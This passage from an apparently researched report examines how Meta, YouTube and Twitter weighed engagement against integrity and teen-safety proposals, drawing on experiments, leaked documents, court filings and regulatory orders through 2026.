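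But they named three cases where reversals are more common: aggressive charging in games, some pricing experiments, and changes to content quality or relevance. When Microsoft deliberately made its Bing search results worse, users at first worked harder to refine their searches, then gradually came back less often. An integrity team could therefore reasonably ask for a longer test than other teams got.

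The evidence for that exception is weak. Sigerson and colleagues cite the same Facebook and YouTube tests as the earlier workshop paper, which several of them co-wrote, so their 2026 paper does not independently confirm the pattern. The YouTube example comes from the company itself, which had good reason to publicize a success. The Facebook holdout compared two feeds over two years while the company kept changing its product and rules, so it is hard to say what caused the later decline.

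Facebook's result also depended heavily on clickbait and ad farms. People plausibly tire of a feed full of these posts because the posts disappoint whoever clicks on them, but a false story that flatters partisans may never disappoint them. The holdout is therefore weak evidence about whether demoting political misinformation or hate bait, the proposals that caused the worst fights, would eventually have made up for any usage it lost.

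The two-year result also came too late for most of them. Facebook staff wrote up the one-month result in 2019, so they could not have had the two-year result before late 2020, months after Zuckerberg declined to remove downstream MSI more widely.

Surveys might have offered a quicker answer, by asking people about a post instead of waiting to see whether they stopped using the platform. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a political post "worth your time," and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In 2022 it tested a model that predicted which posts people would dislike, using signals such as clicks on the "X" in a post's corner. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 percent, and scores on the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3 percent. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their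 survey models coincided with better long-term retention, though others did not. The workshop paper found no clear public evidence of this link to retention, and the 2026 paper's list of published reversals includes no test of a survey signal.

### The 2020 election experiments

Experiments with chronological feeds show that a loss of usage can last and even grow. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a feed sorted mostly by date. Their time on the site had fallen 3 percent after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological timeline since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users.

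The most careful public test took place around the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move a random sample of consenting users to chronological feeds from late September to late December. The whole study included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the outside academics had the final say over the papers' content.

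*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that people who kept Facebook's usual feed spent 73 percent more time on the site per day than the average monthly user in the United States, while people with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time on the site than the group with the usual feed. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8 percent in the chronological feed, from 2.6 percent of the feed to about 4.4 percent, but uncivil posts fell by 43 percent.

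An executive could fairly cite this against abolishing ranking, but it is a poor argument against quality ranking. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the usual feed already combined quality terms with engagement predictions. Switching to date order removes the predictions that bring people back and weakens the protection against bad sources. None of the integrity proposals in the leaked files described so far would have done that.

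Another experiment in the same project came closer to what Facebook's staff had wanted. The academics removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds, which cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 percent. It also reduced clicks and reactions, removed more than half of the political news and left participants knowing less about current events. These losses support the complaint that limits on reshares suppress good posts along with bad ones. But the staff's proposal on deep reshares was narrower, because it would have left a friend's first share alone.

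None of these changes measurably altered people's political attitudes. In the project's newest study, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) report on a multimonth experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent. It had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among the people who had seen the most content from those sources. The project's academic leaders cautioned that three months may be too short to show an effect, and that Facebook had already been around for many years.

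The chronological study's control group was later disputed because Facebook's break-glass emergency measures took effect during the experiment, making the control group's feed stricter than usual. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset covering more than a thousand news sources. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent after the election, and argued that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of the difference that Guess and colleagues had reported.

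If the emergency measures cut the share of content from untrustworthy sources in the usual feed by 24 percent, to 2.6 percent, that share would otherwise have been about 3.4 percent. The chronological feed's 4.4 percent would still be higher, but by 28 percent instead of 69. This rough calculation probably overcorrects, because the drop began on November 3, almost halfway through the experiment, and the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently.

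*Science*, which had published the original paper, ran the criticism as a letter in September 2024 with an editorial saying the emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The criticism weakens the claim that Facebook's everyday ranking protected people from misinformation. It is also some of the best outside evidence that the integrity staff's emergency tools worked, since Bagchi and colleagues attribute the drop to measures that Facebook mostly switched off.

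### YouTube: a new metric after years of warnings

In 2012 YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, and engineers rebuilt the recommendation system to reach it. The company was a third of the way there when Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014, and it reached the goal in October 2016. The Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a reprint of Bloomberg's April 2019 investigation, draws on interviews with more than 20 current and recent employees. They described leaders who would not or could not act on staff warnings for fear of reducing engagement.

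Before he left Google in 2016, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed that videos "close to the line" of the rules should stay on YouTube but not be recommended. The proposal went to the head of YouTube policy and was refused. Bloomberg gives no reason for the decision. In early 2018, after a video calling survivors of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors" reached the trending page, policy staff suggested limiting recommendations there to vetted news sources. Management refused this too, and Bloomberg's source did not know why.

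Another employee tried to present the problem in terms executives used every day by grouping "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category. The employee found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. A person familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing the experiment.

Concern about harm prevailed at least once, but the decision was made at Google, above YouTube's management. In October 2017 Wojcicki proposed paying video creators according to engagement. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected the plan partly because it might trap viewers further in "filter bubbles," according to two people familiar with the exchange. Another person said the plan would have made payments too complicated and gave that as the reason.

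A YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement first. She said it had used a "responsibility" metric in recommendations since 2017, with answers from viewer surveys, and had made more than 30 policy updates in 2018.

In January 2019 YouTube announced it would recommend "borderline" videos less often, such as those promoting phony miracle cures or claiming the earth is flat. It expected the policy to affect less than 1 percent of videos. This was essentially Zunger's proposal, adopted more than two years late. Human evaluators rate videos for accuracy, intolerance and potential harm, and their ratings train a classifier that scores the rest.

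YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported that over 30 changes had, by that fall, cut US watch time of borderline videos from "non-subscribed recommendations" by an average of 70 percent. That is a large cut in the viewing that YouTube's software most directly controls. The figure excludes viewing by the channels' subscribers and by people who arrive through links or searches, and YouTube decided which videos counted as borderline.

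YouTube also says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos get relatively few views. Zuckerberg wrote the opposite about Facebook in 2018, that people engage more with posts as they get closer to breaking the rules. The companies may have different audiences, but YouTube wrote this after it had begun demoting borderline videos, which would have lowered their views.

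Researchers at YouTube had more influence once the company changed the metric it was trying to increase. Paul Covington, an engineer who helped design the recommendation system, told a conference in 2017 that a separate product division chose the metric and the engineers then worked to raise it, according to the Daily Herald reprint. He said the choice was "not really left up to us." Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used such metrics to decide how to pay staff and build software, and was developing one called "quality watch time," but had not settled how it would work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that companies often tie employees' performance measures and incentives to engagement. An engineer who demotes a popular conspiracy video may therefore hurt her own performance review if the goal is watch time, while the same work can help her review if the goal counts only videos that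 viewers rate highly.

The change was easier for YouTube to make because many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so it loses revenue when people watch those videos instead of others. YouTube had also been through an advertiser boycott and heavy press coverage of disturbing children's videos in 2017. The published accounts don't show how much of the change was due to that pressure and how much to the staff's evidence, but Zunger had made much the same case in 2016 without success.

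### Twitter: published research and a team that did not last

Twitter's ethics researchers belonged to a group called Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, which Rumman Chowdhury led from 2021. They were unusually free to publish unflattering findings about Twitter's products.

The researchers' clearest success concerned photo cropping at Twitter. In September 2020 users noticed that the site's automatic photo previews seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. The software cropped each photo around the spot where it predicted people would look first. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), company researchers Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra tested it on paired photographs and found a 4 percent departure from equal treatment in favor of white people over Black people, and 8 percent in favor of women over men. They argued that the deeper problem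 was that users could not choose how to present their own pictures. In May 2021 Twitter began showing standard-sized photos uncropped in its phone apps.

This remedy was much easier to adopt than a change to ranking because users had already embarrassed the company, the fix gave them more control, and no other team's growth target depended on the cropping software.

The team's study of politics, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), examined ranking itself. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues compared how far politicians' posts reached among users with ranked timelines and among a group that Twitter had kept on chronological timelines. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The researchers found no consistent sign that it favored extreme parties over moderate ones. They could not say why the left-right difference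 arose, and they did not propose a ranking change to correct it.

Twitter's long-running holdout made that study possible, and outsiders could examine the result because Twitter's managers were willing to publish it. Neither gave the ethics team a say over the timeline. On November 4, 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off about half its employees, including the ethics team. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

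## 2019 to 2026: teen safety research, cost limits and what court records show

Twitter dismissed its ethics researchers, but Meta kept employing people to study the harms of its products. Lawsuits over teenagers' mental health have since forced Meta to hand over much of what they wrote. The most detailed account is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief of more than 200 pages that lawyers for six school districts filed in a California federal court. It cites internal documents and sworn testimony by exhibit number, so readers can usually tell an employee's words from the lawyers' description of them.

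Many of the quotations are only a few words long, and Meta accused the lawyers of cherry-picking. In a related case brought by state attorneys general, the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, refused in 2026 to rule for Meta before trial. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* did not decide whether any particular statement by Meta was deceptive. The records are most useful for the few Instagram proposals where they give both the research finding and the expected cost.

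### Like counts, filters and a refused classifier

Instagram's researchers had concluded that visible like counts led people to compare themselves with others, which they linked to loneliness and poor body image. In 2019 Adam Mosseri, who had left News Feed to run Instagram, announced Project Daisy, a test that hid the counts. Both teens and adults in the test compared their likes significantly less often, according to exhibit 357 of the brief. According to exhibit 388, hiding the counts reduced advertising revenue by 1 percent and time spent by 0.29 percent.

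Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes, but was "unconvinced" that a full launch would be positive. Meta shelved the feature in 2020. Staff noted that they would need stronger evidence than they had brought to "the February Mark review."

The districts' lawyers blame the cost, but the evidence of a benefit was also weaker than they suggest. In a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg, staff reported no change in overall measures of well-being, according to a slide the Wall Street Journal quoted in 2021. People may well have compared likes less often without feeling measurably better in general. One employee complained that leaders had set the bar for improving well-being "too high to be achievable."

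Instagram adopted a weaker form of the proposal in May 2021, when it released hidden likes as an optional setting. It said some people had found the test beneficial and others annoying, because the latter used like counts to see what was popular.

A similar dispute arose over filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Meta temporarily banned them in October 2019 and consulted 18 outside experts, and a large majority recommended keeping the ban. In May 2020 Zuckerberg decided to let people create and share the filters, but told product teams not to promote them in Instagram's effects gallery. Staff listed "competitiveness/growth" among the main considerations, though the brief doesn't estimate how much a ban would have affected either. One senior executive, whose teenage daughter had been hospitalized twice, partly because of body dysmorphia, told Zuckerberg the decision was not "the right call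 given the risks."

According to state complaints from 2023, Zuckerberg's reasons were that people clearly wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing they caused harm. One employee admitted, "we have no idea what the long-term effects will be," but meant this as an argument for caution. With the evidence so uncertain, the decision depended largely on which side had to prove its case. Zuckerberg in effect asked the ban's defenders to prove harm, although the ban was already in place.

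The same worries about appearance led staff to work on a classifier for posts likely to make people compare their looks unfavorably with others', so that Instagram could avoid recommending those posts to vulnerable teens. For a tenth of teens, such posts made up 57 percent of recommendations in Explore, Instagram's discovery page. A former employee testified that Mosseri did not approve the project, and that the data scientist and data engineer working on it quit. The brief gives no reason for his decision.

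### Private accounts for teens

In the fall of 2019, an Instagram researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles about unwanted contact. Almost all thought younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended making accounts private by default for all teens and limiting who could tag them, mention them or add them to group messages.

Meta asked its growth team to estimate the change's effect, and the team projected a loss of 1.5 million monthly teen users a year. The change would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages, according to exhibit 336. By these estimates, it would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions for each monthly teen user lost.

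In April 2020 managers told the well-being researchers that there would be no new default and asked for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made." Two researchers then wrote a note endorsing the existing settings, arguing that new users form positive connections with strangers. In private messages, they called the decision close to the worst possible outcome. Anyone who had only the note would conclude that the researchers agreed with their managers, so other internal memos that support a decision may also not reflect what their writers believed.

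When the question came back that August, the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching the private default. Only the growth team recommended waiting, because it expected the change would mean 2.2 percent fewer teens using the app daily after five years. Meta did not launch the default. Employees later wrote that "the growth impact was too high." The brief attributes the decision only to "leadership."

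Under Eat Your Veggies, the policy and communications departments could block an integrity proposal, but in 2020 one was not launched even though both departments and the lawyers supported it. The two departments seem to have influenced integrity work mainly by preventing changes.

In 2021 Meta adopted a weaker version of the researcher's recommendation. It announced that adults could no longer message teens who did not follow them, and it began preselecting private accounts for new users under 16 at sign-up. Teens with existing accounts kept their old settings. In February 2022 staff found that half of the message requests reaching teens still came from adults, partly because the block did not work when Meta could not predict a user's age. Meta extended private accounts to all teens at the end of 2024, about five years after the recommendation.

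The lawyers calculate that the first year of delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors." They multiply the projected 5.4 million interactions a day by 365, which assumes that the projection was exact. They also describe all of these interactions as involving adults, though the figure in the exhibit, as they quote it elsewhere, covers unwanted interactions in general.

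### Optional settings that few people used

Zuckerberg weakened Sparing Sharing in 2017, but it still applied to everyone. Instagram more often weakened proposals by making them optional. The figures below for Teen Accounts, the package of default protections introduced in 2024, come from Meta. The other figures come from the brief.

| Setting | How people get it | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on comments and messages from strangers | Turn it on | 0.08% of young users |
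| Quiet mode, which mutes notifications | Turn it on | 0.26% of Instagram users |
| Take a Break reminders | Turn it on | 0.45% of users |
| Hidden like counts | Turn it on | 0.72% of users; 3.48% of young users from 2023 to early 2025 |
| Teen Accounts | On automatically | 97% of those aged 13 to 15 |

The last figure partly reflects a rule that teens under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Still, the gap is so large that the choice of default probably mattered more than any other design detail.

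Staff working on Take a Break, which prompts people to stop after 20 minutes, wanted to test it as a default for new teen users. Managers refused the test, calling it a "one-way door," because they feared that switching off a safety feature afterward would look bad. The concern was realistic, but the refusal kept the team from collecting the evidence it needed to make its case.

When Meta launched the feature, it announced that more than 90 percent of teens who set the reminders kept them on. If teens adopted it at the overall rate, about 45 in every 10,000 turned it on and at least 41 kept it on. In August 2026, Mosseri admitted in court that he had promoted new teen safety tools without disclosing low adoption in early testing, according to an AFP report carried by SBS.

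### Arturo Béjar's survey and testimony

Arturo Béjar, an engineering director who had worked on cyberbullying at Facebook until 2015, returned as a consultant in 2019, partly because of how people treated his teenage daughter on Instagram. He worked with the app's well-being team, which surveyed users about bad experiences. In the 2021 results, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days.

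Meta's usual safety statistic was prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, and it made the problem look much smaller. As a hypothetical example, if 1 in every 2,000 posts a teen sees is bullying and she sees 2,000 posts a week, prevalence is only 0.05 percent, but she has about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one such post that week. Prevalence also leaves out cruel messages that break no rule.

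On October 5, 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg, Mosseri, Chris Cox and Sheryl Sandberg about this gap. He asked them to address what users experienced as well as what broke the rules. He later told the Wall Street Journal that Sandberg replied sympathetically and Mosseri met with him, but Zuckerberg did not answer. Meta responded that prevalence and surveys measure different things and that it acts on both. The two measures do differ, but employees usually had more reason to improve whichever number their managers had set as a goal.

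Béjar made that argument under oath in August 2026, at the Oakland trial of four states' case against Meta, which Meta later settled. He testified that performance reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent, according to ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026). "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said. In a leaked memo from 2023, written two weeks after states sued, Mosseri told business teams to focus on teens first and the Threads app second, according to telecomlive's *Leaked documents from 2023 reveal Instagram's strategy to bring teens back*.

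Béjar blamed Zuckerberg for creating a culture that he said made it "practically impossible to deliver features" that addressed safety and well-being, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). He called the optional tools "designed to fail" and compared them to an air bag that drivers must turn on for every trip. On cross-examination he agreed that his colleagues had been well qualified and that neither he nor they had solved the problems they worked on. The problems were hard, as Meta's lawyer apparently wanted to show, but that does not explain why Meta delayed private accounts, which its own teams had recommended launching.

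"Practically impossible" is also too strong a description of the whole record, since Meta eventually made teen accounts private. Béjar left in 2021, so he had no direct experience of that later decision.

His most quoted phrase, "don't ask, don't tell," described Instagram's attitude toward users under 13, whom Meta's rules bar. The states accused Meta of collecting these children's data without parental consent. The phrase did not refer to research policy, though two other former employees have described restrictions on studying young children.

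Mosseri testified the following week and denied hiding safety information from the public, according to ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026). In an earlier trial, he had defended Instagram's choices as a trade-off between "safety and speech" and said users dislike losing features. A Meta spokesperson said the states had no proof that anyone was misled and that the company stood by its record of protecting teens.

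### Explicit limits on safety work

In most of these disputes, nobody told the safety team beforehand how much its proposal was allowed to cost. Reuters reported an exception in November 2025. According to a document from that February, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of total revenue in the first half of the year. That came to about $135 million out of $90 billion. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

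Reuters also found an internal estimate that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue. If the share stayed the same in 2025, the team could have removed only about 1.5 percent of that income before reaching the limit. Stone called the 10 percent estimate rough and too broad, and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. Even if the share were 3 percent, the team could have removed only 5 percent of the income.

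A fixed allowance could help a safety team if the team could spend all of it without asking permission. The Instagram staff who proposed hidden likes had no such allowance and had to justify a 1 percent loss to Zuckerberg. But a limit based on revenue doesn't depend on how much harm remains when the team reaches it.

Meta also limited how much a ranking change could worsen safety. According to Exhibit 392 of the brief, the limit was 0.1 percent for the general population and 0.24 percent for teens. The districts' lawyers cite this as proof that Meta protected teens less, and Meta's expert agreed that this interpretation was "intuitively plausible".

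Meta may have set each limit near the smallest change it could reliably detect. According to another exhibit, teens made up 18 percent of daily users. If their results vary as much as other people's, a test of teens alone has about 1/√0.18, or 2.4, times as much random error as a test of everyone. The teen limit is also 2.4 times the general one. Teens still got less protection under this rule. To hold both groups to 0.1 percent with equal confidence, Meta would have needed to include between five and six times as many teens in its tests.

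Other changes reduced the role of people in prelaunch reviews such as Integrity Review. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90 percent of risk assessments. A product team would fill out a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. People would no longer review projects by default, but would still review those that raised new risks or for which the product team wanted more advice.

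Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for "novel and complex issues." The documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews for youth risk, AI safety and integrity. In October 2025 Business Insider reported on a memo in which Meta told its risk staff that it was cutting jobs because automated reviews required fewer people.

Automating routine work could give reviewers more time for dangerous changes. But under this plan, the team that wants to launch a feature fills out the questionnaire that determines whether anyone else looks at it. A team that does not recognize a risk will not report it. Independent reviewers could catch that mistake only if they also checked some of the changes the software approved.

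### Whether leaks led Meta to study harm less

Meta stopped at least one unwelcome study before Haugen's disclosures. In late 2019 its researchers designed Project Mercury, a study with the survey firm Nielsen that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to exhibit 90 of the brief. Meta then ended the project, on the grounds that negative press coverage had influenced the participants' answers. Stone said in November 2025 that the study's methodology was flawed, according to a report carried by MTV Lebanon.

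This objection is partly reasonable, because people in such a study know they have left Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say they do. But Nick Clegg asked colleagues whether they could really attribute the whole effect to media coverage.

Later research suggests that leaving Facebook has a small benefit. In 2025, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues published a deactivation experiment from the 2020 election project. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's reported emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations. Meta could have reported Mercury's pilot with similar caution instead of keeping it private.

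One employee warned at the time that Meta would look like a tobacco company if it hid bad results and they leaked. In this case, the risk of a leak was a reason to publish the results.

Haugen's leak in 2021 led Zuckerberg to reconsider Meta's research on social issues. On September 15, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram's studies of teenage girls, he wrote to senior executives about this research, "Recent events have made me consider whether we should change our approach," according to *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*. According to Particle.news' summary of the unsealed emails, *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*, executives discussed centralizing access to sensitive studies, outsourcing them or disbanding some teams, and favored centralizing.

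That same month, a Washington Post analysis carried by The Day, *Facebook keeps researching its own harms*, suggested that Facebook might decide such research was more trouble than it was worth. In October Zuckerberg publicly took the opposite position, arguing in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony* that a company that wanted to hide its results would not have set an "industry-leading standard for transparency." Meta had meanwhile published the leaked slides with annotations that played down their conclusions. One of the researchers privately complained that the company was "making us sound incompetent."

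Meta kept studying teenagers after Haugen's 2021 leak. In 2023 it began following 4,000 American teens through a school year, and it surveyed 30,000 teens and 30,000 adults in 12 countries. Both studies were larger than the 2019 study that the leak made famous, which surveyed about 2,500 people. No public record shows how many studies Meta ran each year, so it is unclear whether the total rose or fell after 2021.

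The evidence that employees became more guarded is stronger. The school-year study went ahead only after senior managers resolved a legal dispute about it. One employee objected to its catchy acronym because the name would make the study sound more interesting "when/if it leaks." The districts' lawyers say Meta never disclosed the results of either 2023 study.

Legal staff also changed what executives read. MLex (2026) describes a 2023 chat in which Instagram's well-being team complained as at least six company lawyers edited a slide deck. The lawyers replaced a statement that teens and parents were "worried about social media" with one that they "care deeply" about it. The states' investigation was already well advanced, so the lawyers had an ordinary reason to be careful, and the lawsuit may have influenced them more than Haugen's leak did. Mosseri testified that he could not remember encouraging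 staff to bring him less information, and that he would be surprised if lawyers had recommended hiding sensitive research from him.

The most direct claims of lost research concern virtual reality. In written answers to the Senate, Savage (2025), a former Meta researcher, said that the legal department never allowed studies with children under 13. Sattizahn (2025), another former researcher, wrote that Meta erased evidence of sexual harm to a child under 13 because it was "too risky" to keep. According to Sattizahn, the researchers had interviewed the child's mother with her consent and collected no identifying information.

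Dani Lever, a Meta spokeswoman, said the company had not banned all research about children under 13 and had used research to develop protections such as parental supervision. Privacy law gives Meta a reason to be careful with children's data, though Sattizahn argues that the law did not require the deletion. If the two researchers are right, these restrictions also left less evidence for a future whistleblower or court.

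## 2019 to 2026: legal orders that gave compliance staff and auditors independence

Meta's researchers depended on the company for their data, their jobs and permission to publish. Regulators and courts have given some others stronger protection, including compliance officers whom the chief executive cannot dismiss alone and outside auditors who can read internal documents and report to governments. These positions come from a 2019 US privacy order, the European Union's Digital Services Act and a 2026 court judgment about teenagers.

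### The 2019 privacy order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC had accused it of violating a 2012 order by deceiving users about who could get their data. The FTC (2019) said the new 20-year order would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over decisions affecting privacy.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) required Facebook to create a privacy committee of its board, with no executives or employees on it. Only a nominating committee of independent directors can nominate members. Shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to remove a member over good-faith work on privacy. If a simple majority were enough, Zuckerberg, the controlling shareholder, could have removed members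 alone.

The privacy committee approves the compliance officers who run the company's privacy program, and Facebook can remove one only if a majority of the committee agrees. No integrity manager, including Samidh Chakrabarti of the civic team, is known to have had this protection.

An outside assessor checks the program. Facebook picks the assessor, but the committee and the FTC must approve the choice, and Facebook needs the committee's consent to dismiss the assessor. The assessor can see all relevant material that is not legally privileged, and may not rely mainly on what managers say. It meets the committee every quarter, partly without management present. Facebook must send each full assessment to the FTC within ten days of its completion.

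Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. If the risk is material, as the order assumes for products aimed at minors, staff must list each known safeguard they did not adopt and explain why. Disputes over ranking often left no public record of the reasons for a decision. For example, it is still unclear why Adam Mosseri did not approve the classifier for posts that made teens compare their looks with others'.

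But the company conducts these reviews itself, and they cover only personal data. The order uses "integrity" to mean protecting information from corruption or falsification, not the work of integrity teams. Suppose Instagram wants to choose videos for teens by measuring how long they linger on each one. Reviewers would have to consider what data the app collects, how it uses and shares that data, and whether teens know, but not whether the new feed made teens feel worse. The order also does not state that a person must carry out each review, so it seems to allow the automated assessments that Meta planned in 2025.

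### The paperwork objection

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Chopra (2019) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that Facebook could still decide how much data to collect "as long as it creates a paper trail." He noted that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy practices under the 2012 order while the violations took place. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2019), he wrote that the privacy committee could not veto any management decision and that its "only clear power" was to check that the company had assembled the required paperwork. Zuckerberg must certify compliance every quarter but may rely on written assurances from his staff.

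Christine Wilson, a commissioner who supported the settlement, argued that sending written decisions about privacy risks to Zuckerberg and the board would spread knowledge and accountability through the company (Wilson, 2019). An executive who has received a written warning cannot easily claim later that nobody told him. A false certification can also lead to civil or criminal penalties. Wilson also expected the assessor to "wave caution flags" for the board and the FTC.

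The first assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, examined the six months to April 2021 and found that the foundations of the privacy program were in place but that "substantial additional work" was necessary. Its report went to the FTC, the Justice Department and the board's privacy committee. Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, gave a more positive account in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), writing that the agreement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy.

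In May 2023 the FTC used Protiviti's findings against Meta. Its *Order to Show Cause* accused the company of failing to run an effective privacy program and of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, concluded that the earlier order appeared ineffective.

Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) called the FTC's action "a political stunt." The company denied violating the agreement and complained that the FTC had relied on an assessment of the first six months of a 20-year arrangement. Meta (2024) later said in a filing that it had addressed all the 2021 findings and that a 2023 assessment supported the program's design. The FTC blacked out most details in the public version of its accusations, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the gaps were.

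If Meta did fix everything Protiviti found, Protiviti's report had some effect. Facebook had to give that report to a regulator that could act on it, whereas it could keep Jeff Allen's reports on troll farms to itself.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, covers ranking directly, while the privacy order largely does not. Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" from their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year. They must also do so before deploying features likely to have a critical impact on those risks, according to the text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. The risks include harm to elections, minors and mental well-being.

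In late 2020, by Chakrabarti's account, Facebook manager Guy Rosen refused to allow a study of election-fraud claims. A platform that refused to examine a comparable risk in the EU would now be breaking the law.

Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changes to ranking. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit. The platform hires and pays the auditor and must give them access to relevant data and premises. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to report how it will carry them out or to justify refusing.

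Article 41 requires a compliance function, which *DSA Recital 99* describes as independent from the company's operations. Its head reports directly to the management body and may warn it about risks. The company cannot remove her without that body's prior approval, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, which reproduces the article. This protects her from a product manager whose launch she criticizes, but not from the company's top managers. Under the 2019 order, by contrast, independent directors must consent to a dismissal.

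In the example of the lingering teens, Meta would have to consider their well-being in its yearly assessment. It would have to do this before launch only if the change was likely to have a critical impact, which Meta itself would initially judge. The head of compliance could object to the management body, but the act does not let her block the launch.

Platforms published their first audits in late 2024, but the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, decides for itself whether they comply. On July 10, 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that the design of Instagram and Facebook breached the act. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had not adequately assessed the risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and its remedies had not worked. SCL's *European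 Commission finds Instagram and Facebook’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reported that Meta had failed to consider features such as highly personalized recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll.

If that is right, a company with a protected head of compliance and a yearly outside audit still left its ranking system out of an assessment of that system's possible effects on people. That would be a serious failure of the internal safeguards. But the findings are provisional, as is an April finding about children under 13 on the two apps, described in Digital Watch's *Meta faces EU Digital Services Act breach finding over under-13 access*. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) also questions the legality of the July findings.

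The Commission could object to the omission because Meta had to produce an assessment. It now wants Meta to make the recommendation system "less engagement-oriented," Verfassungsblog reported. Facebook's integrity staff had been asking for such changes since 2019. Unlike the staff, the Commission can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue if it confirms the breach.

### The August 2026 judgment

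On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, according to the timeline in PPC Land (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million.

In August Meta settled with 51 attorneys general during the second week of the Oakland trial at which Arturo Béjar and Mosseri testified. (Meta counts 52 because it includes Texas, which the agreement does not list as a party.) Meta denied the allegations and agreed to pay between about $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion. A federal judge entered the agreement as a judgment on August 26. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), filed by the state attorneys general and Meta, describes more than two years of negotiations involving technical experts as well as lawyers. The main product changes are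 daily time limits and a night-time block for teens, stricter age checks and more tools for parents.

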